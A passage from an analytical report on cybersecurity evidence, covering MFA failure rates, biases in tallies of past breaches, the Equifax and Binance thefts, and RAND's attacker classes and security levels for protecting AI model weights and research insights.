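Protection clearly falls as attacks become more targeted. For text messages it drops from 96% to 76%, so the share of attempts that succeed rises sixfold, from 4% to 24%. For phone prompts, that share rises from 1% to 10%. The targeted sample is small, at 453 checks on 214 accounts, so the true figures could be 6 points higher or lower for text messages and 9 points for prompts.

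The differences between the checks come from how each one handles a fake login page. A phisher can build a page that asks for the code from the text message and passes it on to the real site within seconds. A phone prompt makes this harder because it shows where the login is coming from, which may alert the owner. A security key, a small device that the owner plugs in or holds near the computer, checks the web address itself and will not respond to a fake site, so the owner doesn't have to notice anything. Google's *New research* (2019) reported that no user who relied exclusively on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. The study recorded only two targeted attacks on such accounts, so the evidence is thin, but the way the keys work gives good reason to believe the result.

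The percentages also describe single checks, but targeted attackers try repeatedly, and some succeeded only after facing as many as nine checks. If an attacker had a 24% chance each time and every try were independent, at least one of three tries would succeed 56% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because someone who fails once may lack the skill to succeed at all, but a rate per attempt will still overstate how well a control works against a persistent group.

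These targeted attackers were probably far weaker than a state. Google's summary discusses them in connection with "hack for hire" groups, which charge about $750 to break into one account and may keep trying for more than a month. Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues (2019) studied this market in *Hack for Hire* by posing as buyers and contacting 27 such services. An intelligence service can spend thousands of times as much on one person, so text-message codes would probably stop fewer than 76% of its attacks.

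### Microsoft's 99% figure

The best-known figure for MFA's effectiveness on business accounts comes from Microsoft. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied business accounts in Microsoft's cloud between April and September 2022. Checking every account by hand was impossible, so specialists reviewed a sample of those with suspicious activity and counted the ones that attackers had taken over. The researchers then estimated what fraction of all compromised accounts such a sample would catch, and scaled up the count accordingly.

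Attackers had compromised an estimated 1.0071% of accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a 99.22% reduction in risk. In a separate group of 7,861 accounts where attackers tried to log in with the right password, MFA stopped them 98.6% of the time. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of these cases, compared with just under 1% for Microsoft's authenticator app.

The comparison is observational, and organisations that turn on MFA probably take other precautions too, which would make MFA look more effective than it is. The result for leaked passwords avoids much of this problem, because every attacker in that group had already got past the password. But Meyer and colleagues did not separate targeted attacks from bulk ones, and bulk attacks are so much more common that they must dominate the average. The study also depends on detecting suspicious logins, so an intruder with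 a forged token like those Storm-0558 used might never have appeared in the data.

MFA's overall failure rate of 1.44% for leaked passwords can still be too high for a large organisation. If an attacker tries the stolen passwords of 100 employees, and each attempt independently has a 1.44% chance of getting past MFA, the attacker has about a 77% chance of getting into at least one account. Stopping 98.6% of attacks is excellent for a bank protecting each customer's savings, but an organisation with one valuable secret also needs to limit what an intruder can reach from a single account, so it needs restricted access rights and monitoring as well as MFA.

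### From email to the help desk

Attackers also change their approach in response to controls. In Mandiant's cases, the share that began with email phishing fell from 22% in 2022 to 6% in 2025, while voice phishing became the second most common entry route. Some of the change comes from new categories, because Google's analysts now count live conversations separately from email. Kutscher says attackers have turned to the phone because automated defences against phishing emails have improved.

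One criminal group, which Google calls UNC3944, phoned companies' help desks, pretended to be employees, and asked for new passwords and changes to their MFA settings. If the help desk agrees, it replaces the second factor, so the caller doesn't have to defeat it. Google's results for security keys cover only attempts to log in to an account whose owner still controls the key, not attacks that persuade a help desk to register a different one.

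## What a tally of past breaches can and cannot show

The table sets eleven of the breaches described so far against the three questions.

| Case | What let the attacker in | Basic control that would have stopped the loss | Success another way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPM, 2014–15 | A contractor's stolen password | MFA, if in place before May 2014 | Entry very probable, theft of the files less so |
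| SolarWinds itself | Unknown, perhaps a stolen account | Several candidates, none established | Very probably |
| SolarWinds' customers | A signed update | Blocking the Orion server's outbound connections (borderline basic) | At many targets, but not so many at once |
| Microsoft, 2023 | A signing key, stolen by unknown means | Retiring the key, or an alert about its age (close to basic) | Into some mailboxes |
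| Microsoft, 2024 | A guessed password | MFA | Probably, by a harder method |
| CIA, 2016 | An employee's own access | Blocking removable media | Yes, but with much less data |
| Google, 2022–23 | An employee's own access | None stands out | Yes, but with less data |
| Kaspersky's network | Probably a phishing email with a zero-day | None clear | Almost certainly |
| Kaspersky's iPhones | An invisible message and four zero-days | None clear | Almost certainly |
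| Anthropic, March 2026 | No intruder; public files and a packaging mistake | Private defaults and a release check | No attacker |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A malicious dataset | Narrower access rights, for the worst of the loss | Hard to judge |

In four cases (OPM, Microsoft in 2024, the CIA and Anthropic), a basic control would fairly clearly have stopped the loss. In another three (SolarWinds' customers, Microsoft in 2023 and Hugging Face), the best control was only roughly basic or would have stopped only part of the loss. Poor hygiene is therefore to blame for 36% of the cases if we count only the first group, and 64% if we count both.

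The attackers' persistence is harder to dispute. In all seven cases where the attacker was, or appeared to be, a state, it would probably have got at least some of what it wanted another way. Better controls would mostly have changed how much it took and how soon someone noticed.

Eleven famous cases are far too few to generalise from, but the larger collections also contain many simple attacks. In the dataset of 352 APT campaigns, for example, only 12% involved a flaw that was not yet public. Still, even a large count of known breaches is weak evidence that hygiene failures dominate, because it has problems that more data of the same kind would not fix.

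### Breaches that nobody finds

Suppose investigators know of 100 breaches, 85 simple and 15 advanced. Suppose also that victims discover 80% of simple breaches but only 20% of advanced ones, because skilled intruders hide better. The real totals would then be about 106 simple breaches (85 ÷ 0.8) and 75 advanced ones (15 ÷ 0.2). Simple breaches would make up about 59% of all breaches, compared with 85% of the known ones.

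The result depends only on the ratio between the two discovery rates. In this example, victims are four times as likely to discover a simple breach as an advanced one. At about 5.7 times, the true split would be even, and at any higher ratio most breaches would be advanced. Nobody knows the real ratio. Mandiant's espionage cases went undiscovered almost nine times as long as its typical case, which suggests a large difference in discovery rates, but those figures cover only breaches that were eventually discovered.

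The security researcher Richard Clayton said at a workshop in 2017 that researchers can't always tell whether they are measuring "dim attackers getting caught rather than smart attackers getting through". Massacci and Di Tizio, who quote the remark, agree that this is true at any single point in time. But they argue that even smart attackers are eventually detected, as happened with Stuxnet and SolarWinds, so a decade of reports gives a reasonably accurate picture.

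Massacci and Di Tizio's examples cannot show that every operation eventually surfaces, because an operation that nobody ever found could not appear as a counterexample. Even if every operation does surface, delays distort the count. The Belfer Center paper describes Project Sauron, a spying toolkit whose operators used different infrastructure and techniques for each target, and which ran for at least five years before anyone exposed it. If breaches happened evenly over ten years, and simple ones surfaced after one year and advanced ones after five, researchers would know of 90% of the simple breaches and 50% of the advanced ones at the end of the decade. A known split of 85% simple to 15% advanced would then mean a true split of about 76% to 24%. So if Massacci and Di Tizio are right, the correction is modest and simple breaches are still a clear majority.

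Publicity can also bias the count in the opposite direction. Security companies like to write about unusual attacks, and few people would read a report about another guessed password. Advanced attacks may therefore be over-represented among famous breaches, even if they are under-represented among all discovered breaches.

The result of a tally also depends on whether it counts intrusions or victims. Cimpanu (2026), in *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies*, reported that a gang called n0n broke into an IT provider for the shipping industry and, from there, into more than 40 port authorities and shipping companies. If the gang had got into the provider by guessing a password, a researcher counting intrusions could record one basic failure, while a researcher counting victims would record more than 40 supply-chain compromises.

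### Attackers who take the easy way in

A group that guesses a password may have had a zero-day in reserve. Capable attackers have reason to use the least sophisticated tool that will do the job, which Ben Buchanan calls the "conservation of sophistication" in a Belfer Center paper. Public tools save money and training and make it harder to tell who is responsible. If a victim discovers them, the group's own tools stay secret. Even the richest agencies have limited time and staff. The Equation group, for instance, used its hard-drive tool sparingly.

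The way an attacker got in is therefore better evidence about the victim's weakest point than about the attacker's abilities. Imagine 100 organisations that a state wants to enter, of which 85 lack MFA. The state guesses passwords at those 85 and uses zero-days on the other 15, so a tally would attribute 85% of the breaches to poor hygiene. Now suppose all 85 introduce MFA. If the state is willing to use zero-days on everyone, it still gets into all 100 and MFA prevents no breaches. If it is unwilling to risk any more zero-days, MFA prevents 85. The original tally is the same either way, so it cannot show how much MFA would have helped.

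The truth is probably between the two, because every use of a zero-day risks exposing it. Buchanan argues that solid, unspectacular defences would stop many attackers outright and let defenders concentrate on the few who remain. That is persuasive for an organisation in the middle of a state's list of targets, but less reassuring for the one at the top, because the state would use its zero-days there first.

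Cases where a control obstructed an attacker are better evidence than a count of entry routes, because they bear directly on whether a better defence would have worked. There are few such observations. After Microsoft cancelled the stolen signing key, Storm-0558 almost immediately tried phishing. By contrast, CISA saw no further exploitation on networks where a firewall had blocked the Orion back door.

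### Who decides what the cause was

The people who explain a breach often have a stake in the explanation. Buchanan points out that disclosure laws force many companies to announce thefts of customer data, and that these companies would much rather describe a brilliant attacker than a lapse of their own. Admitting to a weak attacker "raises questions about negligence", according to The Cipher Brief's *Mitigating “The Legend of Sophistication” in Cyber Operations*. A victim's insurance claim is also stronger if the attack seems to have been beyond its control.

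Insurers have the opposite interest. Massacci and Di Tizio, drawing on the columnist Poul-Henning Kamp, note that the standard advice to keep software up to date lets insurers reject claims from customers who did not follow it. Disputes about what caused a breach can therefore be partly about who pays.

Security companies compete for attention, and Mandiant's 2013 report on a Chinese military hacking unit drew so much that other companies began to publish similar reports. Critics call the genre "Advanced Persistent Marketing". Buchanan thought Mandiant's analysis was solid, although many of the unit's methods were not very novel. Some later reports were less careful, and he criticised one for claiming that Russia, not North Korea, had attacked Sony in 2014.

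Investigators can err in the other direction because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was easier to foresee than it really was. Massacci and Di Tizio give the example of a WhatsApp update that fixed a critical flaw the spyware company NSO Group had exploited. WhatsApp's summary for users mentioned only that they could now see stickers at full size. Anyone who put off the update looks careless today, but had no obvious reason to hurry at the time.

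An investigator who looks hard enough will also find a lapse at almost any organisation. Suppose every organisation runs 20 basic controls, each with an independent 95% chance of working on a given day. On that day, about 64% of organisations will have at least one broken control, whether or not they are attacked. Finding a broken control after 64% of breaches would therefore not distinguish the victims from other organisations. To show that a lapse mattered, investigators would have to compare victims with similar organisations that were not breached, or trace how the attacker used the lapse.

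### Equifax and the decisions behind a missing update

The 2017 breach of Equifax allows a small comparison between a breached company and its peers. Equifax is one of the three big US credit reporting agencies, which collect records of people's borrowing. Attackers took personal data on about 148 million people after exploiting a published flaw in Apache Struts 2, free software for building web applications. Kabanov and Madnick (2021), in *Applying the Lessons from the Equifax Cybersecurity Incident*, report that the other two agencies, Experian and TransUnion, had firewalls that filtered requests to their websites and blocked attacks on this flaw. They found no sign that Equifax had one on the breached system. The comparison covers only three companies, and nobody has established that the same attackers tried the other two.

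The Equifax breach looks like a plain failure to patch. US-CERT published a warning about the flaw on 8 March 2017, and the attack began on 13 May, 66 days later. The company's own policy was to fix critical flaws within 48 hours.

Kabanov and Madnick investigated why nobody had installed the update. Using a method derived from the study of industrial accidents, they identified 19 safeguards that had failed, from network equipment up to the board and outside regulators. Equifax's security team had forwarded the warning to more than 400 people, but the person who ran the vulnerable system was not on the list. The team also scanned for the flaw, but looked in the wrong directory. The contract with the outside company that operated the system allowed it six months to install updates, regardless of Equifax's policy.

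The attack went undetected for an equally mundane reason. On 14 March the security team added a rule for spotting attacks on this flaw. But the equipment that decrypted traffic for inspection needed valid digital certificates, and its certificates had expired the previous November. When staff renewed one on 29 July, they noticed suspicious traffic and uncovered the theft.

Managers knew about much of this. In October 2015, Equifax's internal auditors criticised how the company handled updates. Management promised to fix the process by the end of 2016 but missed the deadline, and the auditors did not follow up. Equifax had also started automating certificate renewal in 2016 but had not finished. The board had tied executives' pay entirely to business growth.

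A tally would record the Equifax breach as an unpatched flaw, which is correct but makes the remedy sound easier than it was. The update was free, but Equifax was not organised well enough to reliably find the server that needed it and get somebody to install it. Buying more security products would not necessarily have helped, because Equifax's existing scanning, patching and intrusion detection all failed.

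In *The Rest of the Cybersecurity Story*, Madnick (2022) writes that every major attack his research group studied resulted from what he calls "semiconscious decision-making". For example, a bank's managers might know that its burglar alarm is unreliable but spend the money for a new one on marketing, without considering that the bank might lose all its cash.

That claim is open to the same objection as any other count of breaches. The group studied companies that had been breached, but not companies that put off the same projects and came to no harm. The evidence about Equifax is stronger than the evidence for the general claim, because Equifax's managers had a specific warning, set their own deadline and missed it.

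### Cheaper attacks and the theft from Binance

Past breaches are also a poor guide if the difficulty of attacking is changing. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) describes a debate about AI's ability to find software flaws, prompted partly by a wave of incidents known as "Black October". Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, concluded that AI had given attackers an edge. One of the incidents involved PHP2Shell, a decade-old flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Cimpanu reported that attackers had begun exploiting the flaw by 23 October.

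Once somebody publishes such a flaw, everyone has to install the fix before attackers exploit it. It is hard to say how much AI has shortened that time. Kutscher's estimate that the first attack now comes, on average, a week before the fix is consistent with faster attackers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Attackers could also be quick without AI. In 2017, working code to exploit the Equifax flaw was online three days after the official warning.

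The largest theft of Black October was of about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Binance changed its explanation within days. On 30 October, its *Security Incident Update* suggested that the attacker had got in through one engineer's laptop. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that on 3 November the company described a "sophisticated, multi-stage campaign" that was not "a simple phishing incident". The later account is much more detailed, but it also makes Binance look better.

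In June, an engineer installing a popular AI coding tool downloaded malware with it. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but by then the attackers had learned about the engineer's colleagues. In September a fake recruiter interviewed another engineer and set an assignment that contained malicious code, which Binance's security software missed. By 20 October the attackers had begun to take over two more computers, and on 29 October they used stolen credentials and an internal service to send money out of Binance's wallets. Greig reported that the FBI and other US agencies blamed a North Korean state group, TraderTraitor, and that North Korea denied it.

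Commentators disagreed about how advanced the attack was. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, wrote the day before Binance published its full account that the attackers had shown "extraordinary skill and knowledge". He saw no evidence that AI agents had carried out the theft, but thought its speed suggested that the attackers were using AI to improve their methods. Ori Segal, whose company sells software for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only novelty was the attackers' use of one of Binance's own AI tools to reach the two extra computers. He said the rest, including reused credentials and an overly broad permission, was familiar and did not require an AI model.

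Segal is more convincing about the individual steps, since he could name them. But combining familiar steps over several months without getting caught also takes skill, and Roberts may have meant that.

The fake assignment let the attackers in. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer the user can delete afterwards. This costs almost nothing but is not on the Cyber Essentials list. He also recommends promising employees that they will not be punished for reporting such a mistake, because someone secretly looking for another job has a reason to keep quiet. Narrower permissions would probably have reduced the loss even after the attackers got in.

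The same group would almost certainly have kept trying. Binance said it had stopped 57 North Korean attempts in 2026. If the September approach was the only one that got through, Binance stopped 98% of the attempts and still suffered the biggest cryptocurrency theft ever.

Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, said a week after the theft that the crypto industry suffers three or four hacks a day as AI helps attackers (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). If attacks are becoming cheaper, the basics could matter either more or less, depending on the target and the control. Suppose a company's data is worth $200,000 to a criminal. Without updates and MFA, breaking in costs $1,000, so the attack is profitable. With them, the criminal needs a zero-day that costs $1 million, and gives up. If AI reduces the cost of finding such a flaw to $50,000, the attack becomes profitable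 again, although the company's hygiene is as good as before. If the target were worth $10 million to a state, the attack would have been worthwhile even when the zero-day cost $1 million.

On these invented figures, as attacks get cheaper, updates and MFA protect mid-value targets less well, and those targets start to face the problems high-value targets already had. Neglecting the basics does not become safer, because the $1,000 attack gets cheaper too and criminals can try it on more victims.

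Limited access rights and good monitoring should remain more useful, since they do not depend on how the intruder got in. They also need somebody ready to act on what they reveal. At Binance, the first transfers, worth almost $400 million, set off an alert. The company then lost time working out how to revoke access while the attack was under way, and roughly another $5.9 billion left its wallets.

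## What protection each class of attacker calls for

How well basic security hygiene works depends on who is attacking, so a developer needs a way to match its defences to the attackers it expects. RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, has published two frameworks that do this for AI companies, one for model weights and one for the ideas used to build models.

### Five classes of attacker

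RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind them.

| Class | Roughly equivalent to | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
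| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal gangs, and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-backed groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, some years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The classes describe operations rather than the organisations that run them. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. An AI developer might therefore face either a routine OC4 operation or one of a state's few OC5 operations. Insiders belong to OC3 despite their small budgets because they start with access, and RAND thinks stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a criminal gang.

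### Routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 routes that an attacker could use to get closer to a developer's weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- supply chains
- human intelligence, which means working through people

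For each route, RAND estimated the chance that a single operation by each class of attacker would succeed against an average technology company with only commonly available security. The table shows the estimates for a published flaw, a bribed employee and zero-days.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published flaw with an update available | 40–60% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
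| Bribed or cooperating employee | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Individual zero-days | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| A large stock of zero-days | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |

Success here means completing a step that brings the attacker closer to the weights, so a figure of 80% does not mean an 80% chance that the weights will be stolen.

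Even an amateur has about a 50% chance of making progress through a published flaw that the company has not patched, but little chance with a zero-day. Prompt updates therefore make a large difference against OC1 and OC2. From OC3 upwards, the estimates for published flaws and individual zero-days are the same. If these estimates are right, updates alone would seldom stop a well-funded gang or a state from making progress, although they would force it to use up a zero-day, which is more valuable than a published flaw.

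The threat from bribery rises sharply at OC3. RAND says recruiting an employee is easier than many people assume, because the recruiter can lie about who they represent. For example, an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help someone who claims to share that view.

RAND gives no separate estimate for a chain of zero-days like the four used against Kaspersky's iPhones. Such a chain falls between the last two rows. RAND treats a large stock of zero-days as a separate route because an attacker with 50 can also defeat monitoring software and extra layers of defence that might stop an attacker with two.

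RAND gives OC5 attackers a better than 80% chance of success on 20 of the 38 routes, so closing the easiest ones still leaves many others. If a developer reduced a state's chances to 30% on each of five remaining routes, and the routes were independent, the state would still have an 83% chance of making progress on at least one.

### Where the estimates come from

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies. The experts proposed scores, commented on drafts and debated some of the scores at workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND calls each final score a "center of mass" of their opinions, not a mathematical average. The experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about states, and more about ordinary hacking than about bribery, break-ins or large stocks of zero-days. The scores are therefore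 least reliable for the attackers that matter most to a frontier developer.

They may also be too low. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. And a state that has already built its tools can attack another target for much less than it spent developing them.

RAND generally included a route only if it found a real attack that had used it. It made exceptions if several experts knew of secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought a new kind of attack was likely to emerge. All four routes in the table have precedents. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer. An update that fixed the flaw had been available for more than two years. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, said he did it for money. For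 individual zero-days, RAND cites the attack on Kaspersky's iPhones. For a large stock, it cites a Chinese law that makes people report zero-days to the state before they tell the software's maker. Seizing a data centre by force also has a precedent, since soldiers broke into several during Myanmar's 2021 coup. Such cases show that a route can work but not how often it does, and few involved AI companies.

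AI-specific attacks had the fewest precedents in 2024, but one of them, distillation, has since become much better documented. In distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains a new model on the answers. RAND gave even OC5 only a 40–60% chance of succeeding this way, but warned that the estimate could change quickly. In September 2026 three US agencies said that six Chinese AI companies had run large-scale distillation campaigns against American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND's 2024 estimate may now be too low, though distillation imitates a model's abilities without copying its weights.

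### Why ideas are harder to protect than weights

The second framework covers algorithmic insights, the term *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses for new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Copying a model's weights gives a thief one working model, but a thief with enough computing power, data and skilled engineers can use a better training method in every later model.

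Weights are large files, which helps the defender. If the servers holding a two-terabyte model could send out only one megabyte per second, copying the model would take at least 23 days. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work and how much they would hamper legitimate use. But a description of a new training method might fill only a page, and a researcher could reveal it in conversation.

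A developer can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, but the method that produced them is spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. The intruder who read OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 learned details of its technology without getting into the systems that held its models.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 routes to a developer's ideas, in the same nine categories. Six are new, including former employees, people who coax information out of staff in conversation, and people who read someone's screen ("shoulder surfing").

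The experts consulted for the report thought several routes were feasible for every class of attacker, even OC1, including exposed credentials, wrong settings, deception of staff, former employees and compromised software from suppliers. According to the report, such attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's human and process failures. This partly supports the view that basic failures matter most, since an amateur could exploit them. But the experts judged what attackers could do, not how often they do it, and a state would still have many other options if a developer fixed all these weaknesses.

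This evidence is thinner than the 2024 estimates. Twenty experts took part, ten at a workshop in May 2025 and ten remotely. The published breakdown lists three specialists in human intelligence but only one in AI research. Each expert judged whether an attack route was feasible, yes or no, and the researchers converted the answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means most experts thought an attack feasible, not that it would succeed more than 80% of the time.

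### Where hygiene ends

Each framework sets out five security levels. Level 1 should stop most OC1 attacks, level 2 most OC2 attacks, and so on. For level 5, RAND says only that a developer "could plausibly" claim to stop most OC5 operations. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, and the measures that protect ideas are added to those that protect weights.

| Level | Examples for weights | Further examples for ideas |
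|---|---|---|
| 1 | MFA, regular updates, limited access rights, access logs | Systems that detect intrusions |
| 2 | Weights kept only on servers, security keys, outside security reviews | Research shared only with teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Fewer people with access, software that makes weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme | Formal compartments, separated networks, no USB drives |
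| 4 | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers of defence | Encryption between compartments, travel rules, checks on people leaving secure areas |
| 5 | Weights on an isolated network except when customers are using the model, eight independent layers | Government-style vetting, no remote work, living quarters on site |

RAND generally assigned each measure to the level of the weakest class of attacker with more than a 20% chance of using the route that the measure blocks. Defences against published flaws therefore start at level 1, those against individual zero-days at level 2 and those against bribery at level 3.

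Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe levels 1 and 2 as "security hygiene" that most organisations with sensitive AI techniques could introduce quickly. This definition is broader than the one in Cyber Essentials, which does not require security keys or outside reviews. According to the 2024 report, level 2 mainly means applying the fundamentals everywhere. Microsoft's forgotten test account shows how hard that is for a large company. Level 2 for model weights also does not cover insiders, so a developer that stopped there would be exposed to an employee like Linwei Ding.

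At level 3, the developer has to assume that an attacker is already inside or has a zero-day, so it limits what any one person or program can reach. An insider-threat programme screens new employees and watches for unusual behaviour, and separate networks make lateral movement harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to notice these restrictions, but point out that defence contractors already work under similar ones.

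Compartmentalisation is the main principle for protecting ideas at every level from 2 upwards. At level 2, this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with those who need it. Level 3 requires a written list of who may enter each compartment, which the login system enforces. At level 4, encryption and the operating system keep compartments apart, so even a spy a state has placed on the staff should learn about only one area of research. At level 5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments.

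Compartmentalisation makes AI companies less productive, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for the industry. Thiergart raised this objection despite co-leading a group that is trying to make level 5 possible.

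Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works and may be out of reach without government help. Companies cannot grant security clearances, and secure buildings can take years to plan and construct. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 for weights was not yet possible and would probably need assistance from national security agencies. Thiergart agreed that it requires governments and companies to work together, but thought US clearance procedures were too slow for an industry that employs so many foreign citizens. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the government should treat these companies' security as its own responsibility.

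Nobody has publicly tested the levels against a real state attack. RAND's estimates of attackers' success assume a company at level 1, so they don't cover how far a state's chances would fall at level 3 or 4. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 for weights but disagreed widely about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels are a reasonable guide to which defences a developer still lacks, but reaching level 4 doesn't guarantee that a developer would keep out an OC4 attacker.

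### Where leading developers stand

No leading developer has published an independent assessment that would settle its security level, so the public evidence consists of estimates. The most recent comes from a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3 for model weights, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below level 3, but it retells the same report and adds no independent evidence.

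Other estimates are similar. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts leading companies at roughly level 3 in 2026. In May 2025, Thiergart personally estimated that most were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, that a few might have started on level 4, and that some were much lower. An outside assessment from August 2025, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, guessed that OpenAI was slightly above level 2 and found Google DeepMind's claim to have reached level 2 credible. It doubted xAI's claim that its security would stop a motivated attacker without state backing.

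These sources probably influence one another, and none gives the evidence behind its rating, but they agree that no leading company is ready for a state's top-priority operation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also states that current best practice at these companies falls short of level 5.

A company rated near level 3 for protecting its weights may still fail at the basics elsewhere. Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code by mistake in March 2026, and a worm took credentials from OpenAI's code repositories in May. Neither incident is known to have exposed weights, so both are compatible with the reported ratings. But an attacker can use stolen credentials as a first step towards better-protected systems, so lapses elsewhere in a company can weaken the protection of its weights.

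## How an AI developer could order its security spending

A developer cannot introduce every protection at once, so it has to choose what to do first. Böhme and Moore (2010) proposed a model of this choice called the iterated weakest link. A defender owns something valuable and can block each possible attack on it by paying for a matching defence. The defender knows what the defences cost but can only estimate what each attack would cost an attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest attack that is still unblocked, but only if it would be profitable. After an attack, the defender knows which one was used and can block it before the next round.

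British payment cards are an example. Fraud in shops fell when banks began asking shoppers for a PIN instead of a signature. But the banks had not foreseen how quickly criminals would switch to using cloned cards at foreign cash machines and to buying things remotely without a PIN.

Something similar may happen with model weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary from ai.rud.is, says Anthropic expects stealing them to become more tempting as stricter customer checks and defences against distillation close off the other ways to obtain a model's abilities.

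### Four routes and three budgets

Suppose there are four routes to a developer's weights. Using a stolen password costs an attacker $10,000, exploiting a published flaw $30,000, recruiting an insider $300,000 and using a chain of zero-days $1 million. Three attackers want the weights, with budgets of $20,000, $500,000 and $5 million. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that a defence closes a route completely.

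| Routes the developer has closed | $20,000 attacker | $500,000 attacker | $5 million attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Password | Password | Password |
| Zero-days only | Password | Password | Password |
| Password | Stopped | Published flaw | Published flaw |
| Password and published flaw | Stopped | Insider | Insider |
| Password, published flaw and insider | Stopped | Stopped | Zero-days |

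A developer that spent its whole budget on stopping zero-days would stop none of the three attackers, because they could all still get in with a password. Closing both cheap routes, which is roughly what basic hygiene does, stops only the smallest attacker, but raises the price of a break-in for the other two from $10,000 to $300,000. The richest attacker can then pay for only 16 break-ins instead of 500, so a company low on its list of targets might escape, but a leading AI developer cannot count on that.

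Judging each defence separately can also be misleading. Once the developer has dealt with passwords, patching alone stops none of these three attackers, because the two who remain can also afford an insider. It would stop an attacker with $100,000. But measures against insiders would stop neither of the remaining two until the published flaw was patched. A manager who asked how many attackers each project would stop might cancel the patching, and so waste the money spent on measures against insiders.

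### When it makes sense to wait

Böhme and Moore found that it can be rational to leave some routes open at first and accept some breaches as a result. In their model with 25 possible attacks, a moderately uncertain defender with only one chance to invest bought 12 defences and suffered attacks in 2.4% of rounds. A defender who could add more later began with nine and suffered attacks in 6.1% of rounds. But the second defender wasted less on unnecessary defences and earned a 53% return on its security spending, compared with 31% for the first.

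That is a fair defence of a company that loses something replaceable, but a poor guide to protecting weights. In these calculations, an attack costs the defender $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million, so the defender can afford to learn from its losses. A developer cannot take back stolen weights, and it may never find out how the theft happened, or even that it did. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's own costs, though they acknowledge that weak security may harm other people.

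A developer can find its weak points more safely by paying people to attack it. Anthropic (2026) lists plans from October 2024 to have outside testers simulate insider threats and supply-chain compromises. The plans also included fake model weights that would trigger an alert if an intruder touched them.

### Limiting the loss whatever the route

Some measures make model weights harder to steal regardless of how the attacker got in. The simplest is to keep fewer copies, because an attacker needs to steal only the least protected one. Commercial growth makes this harder. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect, partly because it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

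The developer could also require a second employee to approve any access to the weights. In the example above, an attacker who needs two insiders has to pay $600,000, which is more than the middle attacker has. The attacker also has to approach two people, either of whom might report the approach. Approval works less well if the second employee receives dozens of requests a day and accepts them out of habit, and it fails if an intruder can take control of the approval system.

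A developer can also cap the data that leaves its network. At 1 gigabyte a day, copying 1 terabyte takes 1,000 days. Mandiant's espionage cases went undiscovered for a median of 122 days, in which time a thief would have copied about 12% of the file, and part of a model is far less useful than all of it. The details of the cap matter, though:

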